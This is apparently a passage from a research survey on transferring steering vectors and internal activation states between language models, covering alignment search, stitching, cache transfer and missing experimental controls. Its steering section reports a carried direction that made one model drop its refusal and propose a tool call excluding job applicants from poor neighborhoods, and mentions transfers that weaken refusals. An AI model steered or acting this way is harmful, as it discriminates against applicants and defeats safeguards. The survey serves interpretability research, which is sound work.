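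*PRISM* takes particular care to keep the behavior being transferred out of the data used to fit the map. Bonás and colleagues study cases in which a language model proposes a harmful action through a software tool, such as a function that filters job candidates. They found a direction associated with such proposals in a smaller model, fitted the map only on harmless tool requests, and used it to carry the direction to a larger model of the same family. They tested Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, Ministral 3 8B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and report successful transfer to models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, Ministral 3 14B refused to exclude job applicants who had gone to public school or lived in poor neighborhoods, but proposed a tool call to exclude them when the carried direction was added.

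Keeping the two sets of data apart matters because of a simple identity. Let $e(x)=h_T(x)-T(h_S(x))$ be the map's error on prompt $x$, where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the two models' activations. If $v_T$ is the native vector from the same two sets of prompts, then

$$v_T-Wv_S=\bar e_{+}-\bar e_{-},$$

where $\bar e_{+}$ and $\bar e_{-}$ are the average errors on the two sets. If the map's errors are about the same on both, the carried vector is nearly the native one, and it will steer the target whenever the native one does. A map fitted on the contrasting prompts themselves can achieve this just by learning where the target puts each set. According to Bello and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) fitted its maps on the same data as its steering vectors. They add that it relied mainly on nonlinear maps and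 had mixed or negative results with affine ones.

The identity also limits how much a successful transfer can tell us. Much of the result may come from two separate facts, that the models' activations correspond on the contrasting prompts and that the native vector steers the target. An experimenter could check the first by measuring the cosine similarity between the carried and native vectors, and the second without using the source model.

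### Models from the same family

Each pair described here consists of two sizes of one model family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. They may have even more in common. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 9B Gemma 2 model, for example, was trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate another model. Two models that imitate the same teacher could share directions for that reason alone.

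These results therefore support the modest claim that similar training produces corresponding directions. They provide much less evidence about the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts convergence between models with different training data and designs. Bello and colleagues explicitly limit their hypothesis to models that share a tokenizer and training data. They leave transfer between model families to future work and name differing tokenizers as a major obstacle. If two models split a sentence at different places, there is no obvious way to pair up their activations token by token.

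It is unclear how far shared output embeddings explain these transfers. Lee and colleagues found little similarity between the token embeddings of Gemma 2 models, yet Chen's team and Bello's team each had partial success with transfer in that family. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. However, a fitted linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it may map one set of embeddings to another even when their cosine similarities differ.

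The layer where the direction is added also matters. In the Llama pair, Bonás and colleagues added the carried direction after the second-to-last of the larger model's 80 layers, where almost no processing remains before the model chooses its next token. They added it much earlier in the other two pairs, with about 24 of 64 layers left in Qwen and about half of the 40 layers left in Ministral.

### Steering within a single model

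Steering is often unreliable even within a single model, which limits what transfer between models can show. Da Silva and colleagues tested two steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both methods store a task, such as giving a country's capital, in a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is a hidden state copied from a prompt with examples. The team compared the results with each model's accuracy when its prompt contained five worked examples.

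Even with the best layer, strength, and number of heads for each case, function vectors reached 90 percent of that accuracy in only 52 percent of the combinations of model and task, and task vectors in 35 percent. The best layer also varied widely. The transfer studies mostly use differences between averages instead, so these rates don't apply to them directly. But Da Silva and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who found that some concepts are hard to steer with difference vectors too. A transfer may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the map or to any difference between the models.

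Successful steering can also be misleading. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ask whether a steering vector puts a model into the state it would naturally use for a task. They compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing scrambled ones, and used function vectors to restore the right behavior on the scrambled prompts. A Qwen model turned verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish.

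The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. They produced 54 percent of a reference effect in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. The reference effect came from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the natural length, less than 2 percent of the effect remained. Copying in the natural activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect.

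The study also tested other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none of them had much of the desired effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three of them produced between 61 and 67 percent of the reference effect, more than the correct vector did, and one of these three was the function vector for another task. A random direction produced 18 percent. The study covers only one task and layer per model, but the Qwen result shows that a vector for the wrong concept can pass an ordinary steering test.

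### Missing controls

For steering, Bello, Lee and Chen and their colleagues each compare the carried vector with no steering and with a native vector. Bello and colleagues also tried maps fitted on two different mixtures of text in the refusal test. None of the three papers reports any of these controls for its carried steering vectors:

- **A random direction of equal length.** This would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the behavior. In a two-choice test, a vector that merely confuses the model pushes its answers toward an even split, which looks like an increase in any behavior it usually avoids.
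- **The wrong concept.** If a carried vector for narcissism weakened refusals as much as the one for refusal, the transfer would not be specific. This control would be especially useful for Bello and colleagues, because their bias term adds the same component to every carried vector.
- **A shuffled map.** Here the experimenter fits the map on the source's activations for one text and the target's for another. If vectors carried by this map worked too, the correspondence between the models would be irrelevant. Random directions don't replace this test, because even a shuffled map tends to send vectors toward the directions in which the target's activations vary most.

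These controls matter least for the language experiment, since a random disturbance is unlikely to make a model write fluent Portuguese. It would still be useful to know how often the transferred Spanish vector produces Portuguese.

### From a shared direction to a shared step

If a transfer passes these controls, both models have a direction for the concept, the two directions correspond, and adding each direction to its own model changes behavior in a similar way. This is reasonable evidence that the models share a variable, at least in a loose sense. It doesn't show that they compute the variable in the same way, because adding a vector bypasses the layers that would normally produce it. It also doesn't show which later steps use the variable.

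Suppose two models each keep a running count, and adding a vector from the first makes the second give larger answers. The vector may have raised the count, or it may only have made words for large numbers more likely. Researchers can distinguish these by setting the count to a specific value, such as 5, and varying the next instruction. If the model uses that count, it should answer 7 when told to add two and 10 when told to double it.

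Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind within single models. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down each state as it went. Each state includes a bit (a 0 or a 1) that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the activations at the written bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the visible text. The model then applied the next move to the altered value in 80 percent of cases for one set of rules and 91 percent for another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A Mistral model trained on the same task behaved the same way.

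The team edited each model with directions from its own activations. Transferring an edit from the Qwen model to the Mistral model would be a much stronger test than those done so far. If the Mistral model then applied every possible next move correctly to the value set by the edit, the two models would share a variable and at least one step that uses it.

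## Replacing one model's internal state with another's

Adding a steering direction leaves the receiving model's own state in place. A stricter experiment replaces part of that state with the matching part of another model's state. If the receiving model then behaves as though it had computed the other model's value itself, the two models probably hold that value in corresponding variables. Researchers have tried this with small networks that count and with language models, and the results are very mixed.

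### Model Alignment Search

Grant developed Model Alignment Search, or MAS, for this purpose. It extends interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between two runs of one network, to pairs of networks. Each network spreads a variable such as a count over many neurons in its own way, so MAS learns a rotation for each network that gathers the variable into the first few coordinates. To move a count from network A to network B:

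1. Run A and B on different sequences and record their states, $h_A$ and $h_B$.
2. Rotate each state with its own network's matrix, which gives $Q_Ah_A$ and $Q_Bh_B$.
3. Overwrite the first few coordinates of B's rotated state with A's, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the result back and let B continue from there.
5. Check whether B's output is right for A's count.

If the two states have the same length, the new state is

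$$h_B^{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\bigl((I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\bigr),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose A has seen three symbols and its rotated state is $(3,\,-2)$, while B has seen seven and its rotated state is $(7,\,0.4)$. The swap gives B the state $(3,\,0.4)$. If two more symbols follow, B should produce five responses. Some of Grant's swaps happen partway through the counting like this, so they test whether the receiving model can continue counting from the transferred value as well as report it.

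Gradient descent adjusts the rotations until the swaps have the predicted effects, while both networks stay frozen. Training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The swaps within a network help keep the rotations from mixing the count with unrelated activity. The MAS score is the share of new swaps, in the direction that works worst, after which the receiving network gets every predictable symbol right.

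### Networks that count

In Grant's main task, a model had to count between 1 and 20 symbols and produce the same number of responses. He trained GRUs, which are recurrent networks that update a single state vector after each symbol, and small transformers. All of them reached more than 99.99 percent accuracy.

Swapping hidden states between two GRUs with different random starting points worked well, and so did swapping input embeddings. But RSA was much lower for the embeddings than for the hidden states, partly because Grant computed it with rank correlation. The RSA values rose almost to their maximum when he used ordinary correlation instead.

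Swaps between GRUs and transformers, by contrast, had a low success rate, although CKA and RSA suggested some resemblance between their hidden states. Grant explains this with earlier work on how the two kinds of network count. A GRU has to carry the running count in its state, while the transformers recompute it from the earlier symbols at every step. Changing a transformer's state at one step therefore doesn't change the count it uses at the next.

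This is a good example of similar geometry with a different causal role, though the evidence comes from two networks of each kind and covers only the state at a single position. A transformer's count might still correspond to the GRU's if an experimenter swapped the states at all earlier positions together. Grant has a version of MAS that does this, but he used it on the embeddings, not the hidden states.

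MAS can also compare one variable at a time. Grant trained more GRUs to output the count's remainder after division by 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Within each network, a single number variable explained the behavior well. Swapping that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks appear to encode numbers differently depending on the task.

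Another set of GRUs did arithmetic on sequences such as "4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18", tracking the running total and the number of operations left. The counting networks' variable was largely interchangeable with the number of operations left, but less so with the running total. Part of the difference came from the range of values, since there were at most 10 operations but totals went up to 20. Restricting the totals to 10 or less improved the swaps but didn't eliminate the difference. One plausible reason is that the count and the number of operations left change by one at each step, while the running total can change by more.

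Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on either toxic or nontoxic text. Next-token prediction was better after swaps between two toxic models than after swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one. Nontoxic models showed no significant difference. All the copies started from the same model, so the experiment concerns the effects of fine-tuning and has little bearing on whether separately trained models converge.

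#### Why stitching is easier to pass

Between GRUs trained to count, MAS needed to swap about 4 dimensions to work well, but stitching was nearly perfect with a map that passed only 2. Stitching replaces the receiver's whole state, so the map only has to produce one state that works for each behavior. It can also draw on information that the sender encodes but never uses. MAS keeps the rest of the receiver's state, and the same coordinates have to work for swaps in both directions between the networks and for swaps within each network.

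MAS also needs fewer matrices to compare many models, because it uses one per model. Comparing 10 models takes 10 matrices, while stitching every pair in both directions takes 90. However, both methods train their maps on the behavior they then use as evidence.

### A negative result with two Pythia models

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) used two Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. They fitted the map between the models only to match their internal states. The models share a tokenizer, so their states correspond token by token. The task was to answer questions that require combining several facts from a passage.

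They trained a linear map to predict the larger model's states, scaled to length 1, from the smaller model's. It fitted well, with an average cosine of 0.97 between predicted and real states. They then put the translated states into the larger model two thirds of the way through its layers, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase. The table shows results for 396 questions (averaged over three runs for most conditions), with the change from no injection in percentage points:

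| What the receiver got | Accuracy | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0.088 | |
| Its own states, written back in | 0.088 | 0 |
| A weak addition of the translated states | 0.093 | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.3) |
| A partial blend of translated and own states | 0.049 | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| Translated states as a full replacement | 0.0025 | −8.6 (−10.2 to −7.0) |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.0076 | −8.1 (−9.7 to −6.6) |
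| Translated states from other questions | 0.0059 | −8.3 (−9.9 to −6.7) |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0 | −8.8 (−10.5 to −7.2) |

Writing the receiving model's own states back into it changed nothing, so the procedure did no damage. Full replacement reduced the number of correct answers from 35 to about one out of 396. The translated states were far too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting this recovered only two answers. Zhang and Xin conclude that a close match between states doesn't make them usable by another model.

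That conclusion is fair for this map and this pair of models. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the two models compute differently, because it left little room for a transfer to succeed. Before any transfer, the larger model answered fewer than 9 percent of the questions correctly. It also had the full passage and question in its prompt, so the smaller model had no information that the larger one lacked. A separate condition kept the question but replaced the passage with a text that the smaller model had written from it. The larger model did about as well (0.083), which suggests that it had made little use of the passage.

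The weak addition used a strength of 0.01, so even if the translated vector had been as long as the receiver's own state before scaling, it would have changed that state by only about 1 percent of its length. Almost any vector added at that strength would probably leave accuracy close to the baseline.

States from the wrong questions did no worse than states from the right ones. Zhang and Xin interpret this control as a sign that the identity of the question carries the remaining signal, but the results don't support this. Accuracies of 0.0025, 0.0059 and 0.0076 correspond to one, two and three correct answers, too few to show whether the match between state and question mattered.

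Nor is a cosine of 0.97 as close as it sounds. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are

$$\sqrt{2-2\times0.97}\approx0.24$$

apart, so after rescaling, the error is about a quarter as long as the state. If the receiver's states for different questions differ by less than that, the error can hide the differences.

### Injecting a question that the receiver has not seen

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tested a receiver that lacked the sender's information. The study first appeared in August 2026, and its author revised it in November. It covers three models that read from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5. The author wrote down the success criteria before running each test.

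For each pair of models, the study trained a small nonlinear network to turn the first model's middle-layer state for a question into the second model's. It then checked whether the result was closer to the second model's real state for that question than to any of its states for 19 other questions. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. For the three pairs of left-to-right models, the trained networks succeeded 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 15 percent for untrained networks. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the trained network succeeded 5 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

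For the injection test, the target model received only the prompt "Answer:". The study replaced the state at the prompt's last token with a translated state for one of 10 questions, then had the model generate 25 tokens of text. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of this text was closer to its representation of the injected question than to those of the other 19. As a control, the study injected the translated state of a wrong question.

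| Source and target | Matching translated states | Injection, right question | Injection, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Injection worked for one of the three pairs, although the translated states matched about equally well in all three. The matching test is easier to pass because a translated state only has to be closer to the right state than to 19 others. A state can pass and still be far from anything the target model normally produces.

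Even the positive result is fragile. Transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 7 of 30 trials with the right state and in none with the wrong one, which gives $p=2\times(1/2)^7\approx0.016$, or 0.047 after correcting for the three pairs tested. These values require independent trials, but the 30 trials were 10 questions repeated three times each, so they were not independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, the same calculation by question would give $2\times(1/2)^3=0.25$.

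The generated text rarely answered the injected question. A question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and a question about a bicycle's wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. Something like the general topic seems to have transferred, which fits the evidence that models agree more on broad structure than on detail. The paper claims only that an activation pattern can affect another model's output without having the same meaning in that model.

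#### Synonyms and untrained networks

One of the study's two controls on similarity scores tested whether the models place words together because they mean the same thing or because they occur in the same contexts. It used 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of near-synonyms, chosen for their dissimilar spellings. Associated words were significantly closer than random pairs at every tested layer in Qwen2 and Mistral. Near-synonyms were significantly closer at every tested layer only in Mistral. In one layer of Phi-3, near-synonyms were less similar than random pairs (0.689 compared with 0.805).

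This suggests that, in most of these models, the measured similarity reflects which words occur together more than what they mean. The test is weak because it used only 12 pairs of each kind. Oddly, Mistral had the most consistent results for synonyms but was also the target where injection failed.

The other control compared the trained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 with untrained copies:

| Score, middle layers | Trained | Untrained |
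|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The CKA similarity between the networks was far higher before training than after. The paper attributes this to a few very large activations that dominate CKA in trained models. That could explain why the trained value was low, but not why the untrained value was so high. The untrained value may be mostly due to chance, because the two lists contain at most 48 words and the models' vectors have hundreds of coordinates.

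### Larger tests with attention caches

Zhang and Xin's study and the four-model study are both small preprints. AI agents wrote the four-model study's code, ran its analyses and drafted its text, according to its author. Larger experiments come from research on communication between language models, which mostly transfers attention caches. A transformer's attention cache stores a key and a value for each token at each layer. When the model processes later tokens, the keys determine how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values hold the information that attention passes on.

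Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, asked whether existing methods of this kind really use the sender's message. They compared the receiver's accuracy with the right message ($A_M$), with a message about another question ($A_D$), and with no message ($A_R$). The difference $A_M-A_R$ is the benefit of the whole system, and $A_M-A_D$ is the part that depends on getting the right message. In percentage points:

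| Method | Test | $A_M-A_R$ | $A_M-A_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | Basic science (OpenBookQA) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache | Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 4.86 | 0.60 |
| Draft-KV | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 40.59 | 41.64 |

The two earlier methods kept almost all of their improvement when the message was about a different question. In Cache-to-Cache, the trained connection seems to have adapted the receiver to the test in a way that hardly depended on the sender. Replacing the sender with a larger model that scored 30 points higher on its own raised the combined accuracy by only 3.5 points. Someone comparing only $A_M$ with $A_R$ might have taken these gains as evidence that the models could use information in each other's states.

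In Draft-KV, Wu and colleagues' own method, the sender first drafts an answer, and linear maps translate the draft's keys and values into a separate memory that the receiver can attend to. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 78.04 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 37.45 percent alone and 36.40 percent with the wrong message. The right message helped in all 35 combinations of models and tests, and the translated draft beat the same draft sent as text in 33 of them.

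These results show that one model can use quite specific information from another model's states through a linear map. They are weaker evidence of shared computation. Wu and colleagues trained the maps first to make messages readable and then to produce correct answers, and the sender's draft already contains its answer. The small receiver may therefore be reading an answer that it could not have worked out in a similar way. The translated states are also added to the receiver's own memory without replacing any variable in it.

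*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested receivers that had not seen the sender's input. Across six pairings of Qwen3 models and six benchmarks, its cache transfer beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 cases. Transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also beat text on three benchmarks. Withholding the input answers the objection that the receiver already has the information, but the training again included the receiver's output.

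A method that needs no training avoids that problem. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of Qwen3 models of different sizes by simple interpolation, and reports that this improves the receiver's performance and can outperform both original models. If the gain disappears when the cache comes from another question, that would suggest that these models use nearly the same coordinates for their keys and values. However, the method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the models belong to one family and share a tokenizer. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) uses regression to fit linear maps that match the receiver's keys and values, without training on answers.

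### Why a transfer can fail between models that compute alike

A transfer may fail because of how the experimenter inserted the state. The simplest problem is the length of the inserted vector. In the Pythia experiment, the unscaled replacement vectors were so short that the outputs of the next few layers could easily swamp them, whatever information they carried.

The position of the replaced state also matters. In the four-model study's pilot tests, replacing the state at the first token ruined the rest of the generation. Left-to-right models often have an unusually large activation there that hardly depends on the content. It is so large that including it in the study's average over tokens gave even random pairs of words a cosine of about 1. Zhang and Xin appear to have replaced the states along the whole prompt, including the first token's. The damage from replacing that first state could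 explain why states from the right and wrong questions did equally badly. Including the first token might also have contributed to the map's high cosine of 0.97.

Combining the internal states of two closely related models can produce behavior that neither model shows on its own. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between a base model called Apertus and a fine-tuned version of it. On the study's measure, the base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned one −0.04. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the text in question, its score fell to as low as −0.48, far below what either model scored on its own.

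Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how combining parts of a network's natural states can produce a state outside their usual range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, including $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce some states outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common types of intervention on trained networks produced states that differed from natural ones.

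Suppose a later neuron activates only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Within the disc their sum never exceeds about 1.41, so the neuron is always inactive in normal use, but it activates at $(1,1)$. The swap may then fail because the neuron causes an error, even though the two models' variables correspond, or it may produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never uses naturally.

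An unnatural state can be harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. As a first step toward a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each altered state toward a recorded natural state with the same values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the altered states more natural without making the interventions less accurate.

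### Why a transfer can succeed between models that compute differently

A flexible enough map can create the match that an experimenter hopes to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this for causal abstraction, the method of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. If there is no limit on the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

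- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own state, the map can in effect recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and produce a state that makes the network give the right output. The experimenter would then attribute the map's computation to the network.

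The same argument applies to two models. If model A gives every input $x$ a different state $h_A(x)$, one can define

$$T\bigl(h_A(x)\bigr)=h_B(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Model B then receives exactly its normal state and behaves as usual, even if model A is an untrained network that does nothing useful with its input.

Such a map could amount to a huge lookup table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn surprisingly good maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. They tested the maps on examples left out of training. With a nonlinear map of eight layers, swapping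 this variable worked perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a small network with random weights on another task, swaps worked more than 80 percent of the time.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Requiring a linear map therefore makes the test more meaningful, but it assumes that models encode the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that some are encoded differently. If researchers allow more flexible maps to find those variables, they risk finding variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

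This objection applies less to MAS than to methods that use nonlinear maps. A rotation of 128 coordinates has 8,128 adjustable numbers, about half as many as an unrestricted linear map, and it can't stretch or shrink individual directions. The low scores between GRUs and transformers also show that its rotations can't align every pair of networks that solve the same task. Still, the stitching experiments with clustered noise showed that even an affine map can produce a false match when it is trained to produce correct outputs.

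Several checks would make a successful swap more convincing. Swapping in states from an untrained model should fail, as it should in stitching. The experimenter can also hold some values out of training, for instance by fitting the rotations on counts up to 10 and testing them on counts from 11 to 20. A map that has only memorized useful states should fail on the new counts. An even stricter check, used in the best steering experiments, is to fit the map to match states and test it on behavior, but a failure is harder to interpret.

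### Reading the score and the transfer together

The table lists what one can reasonably conclude from each combination of results. These conclusions assume that the alignment score is calibrated and that the receiver works normally when the experimenter writes the receiver's own state back into it.

| Alignment score | Transfer result | Reasonable conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works with the right state and fails with mismatched ones; map fitted only to match states | The sender's state predicts a variable that the receiver uses | Whether the sender uses it too, and how each model computes it |
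| High | As above, in both directions, and later steps use the borrowed value correctly | The models share a variable and at least one step that uses it | The steps before the swap, and inputs outside the test |
| High | Works, but only with a map trained on the receiver's behavior | The sender's state contains usable information | Whether the map created the match; an untrained sender would help to tell |
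| High | Works equally well with mismatched states | The trained connection improves the receiver | Whether the models share anything |
| High | Fails, although the receiver lacked the information and could have used it | Similar geometry was not enough for this map at this layer | Whether another layer, position or map would work |
| High | Fails, but the receiver had nothing to gain | Almost nothing about shared computation | Nearly everything |
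| Low | Works with the right state and fails with mismatched ones | The score missed information that matters to the receiver, perhaps because it takes up little of the variance | The same questions as for a high score |
| Low | Fails | No evidence of shared computation | Whether the models share variables that neither test could detect |
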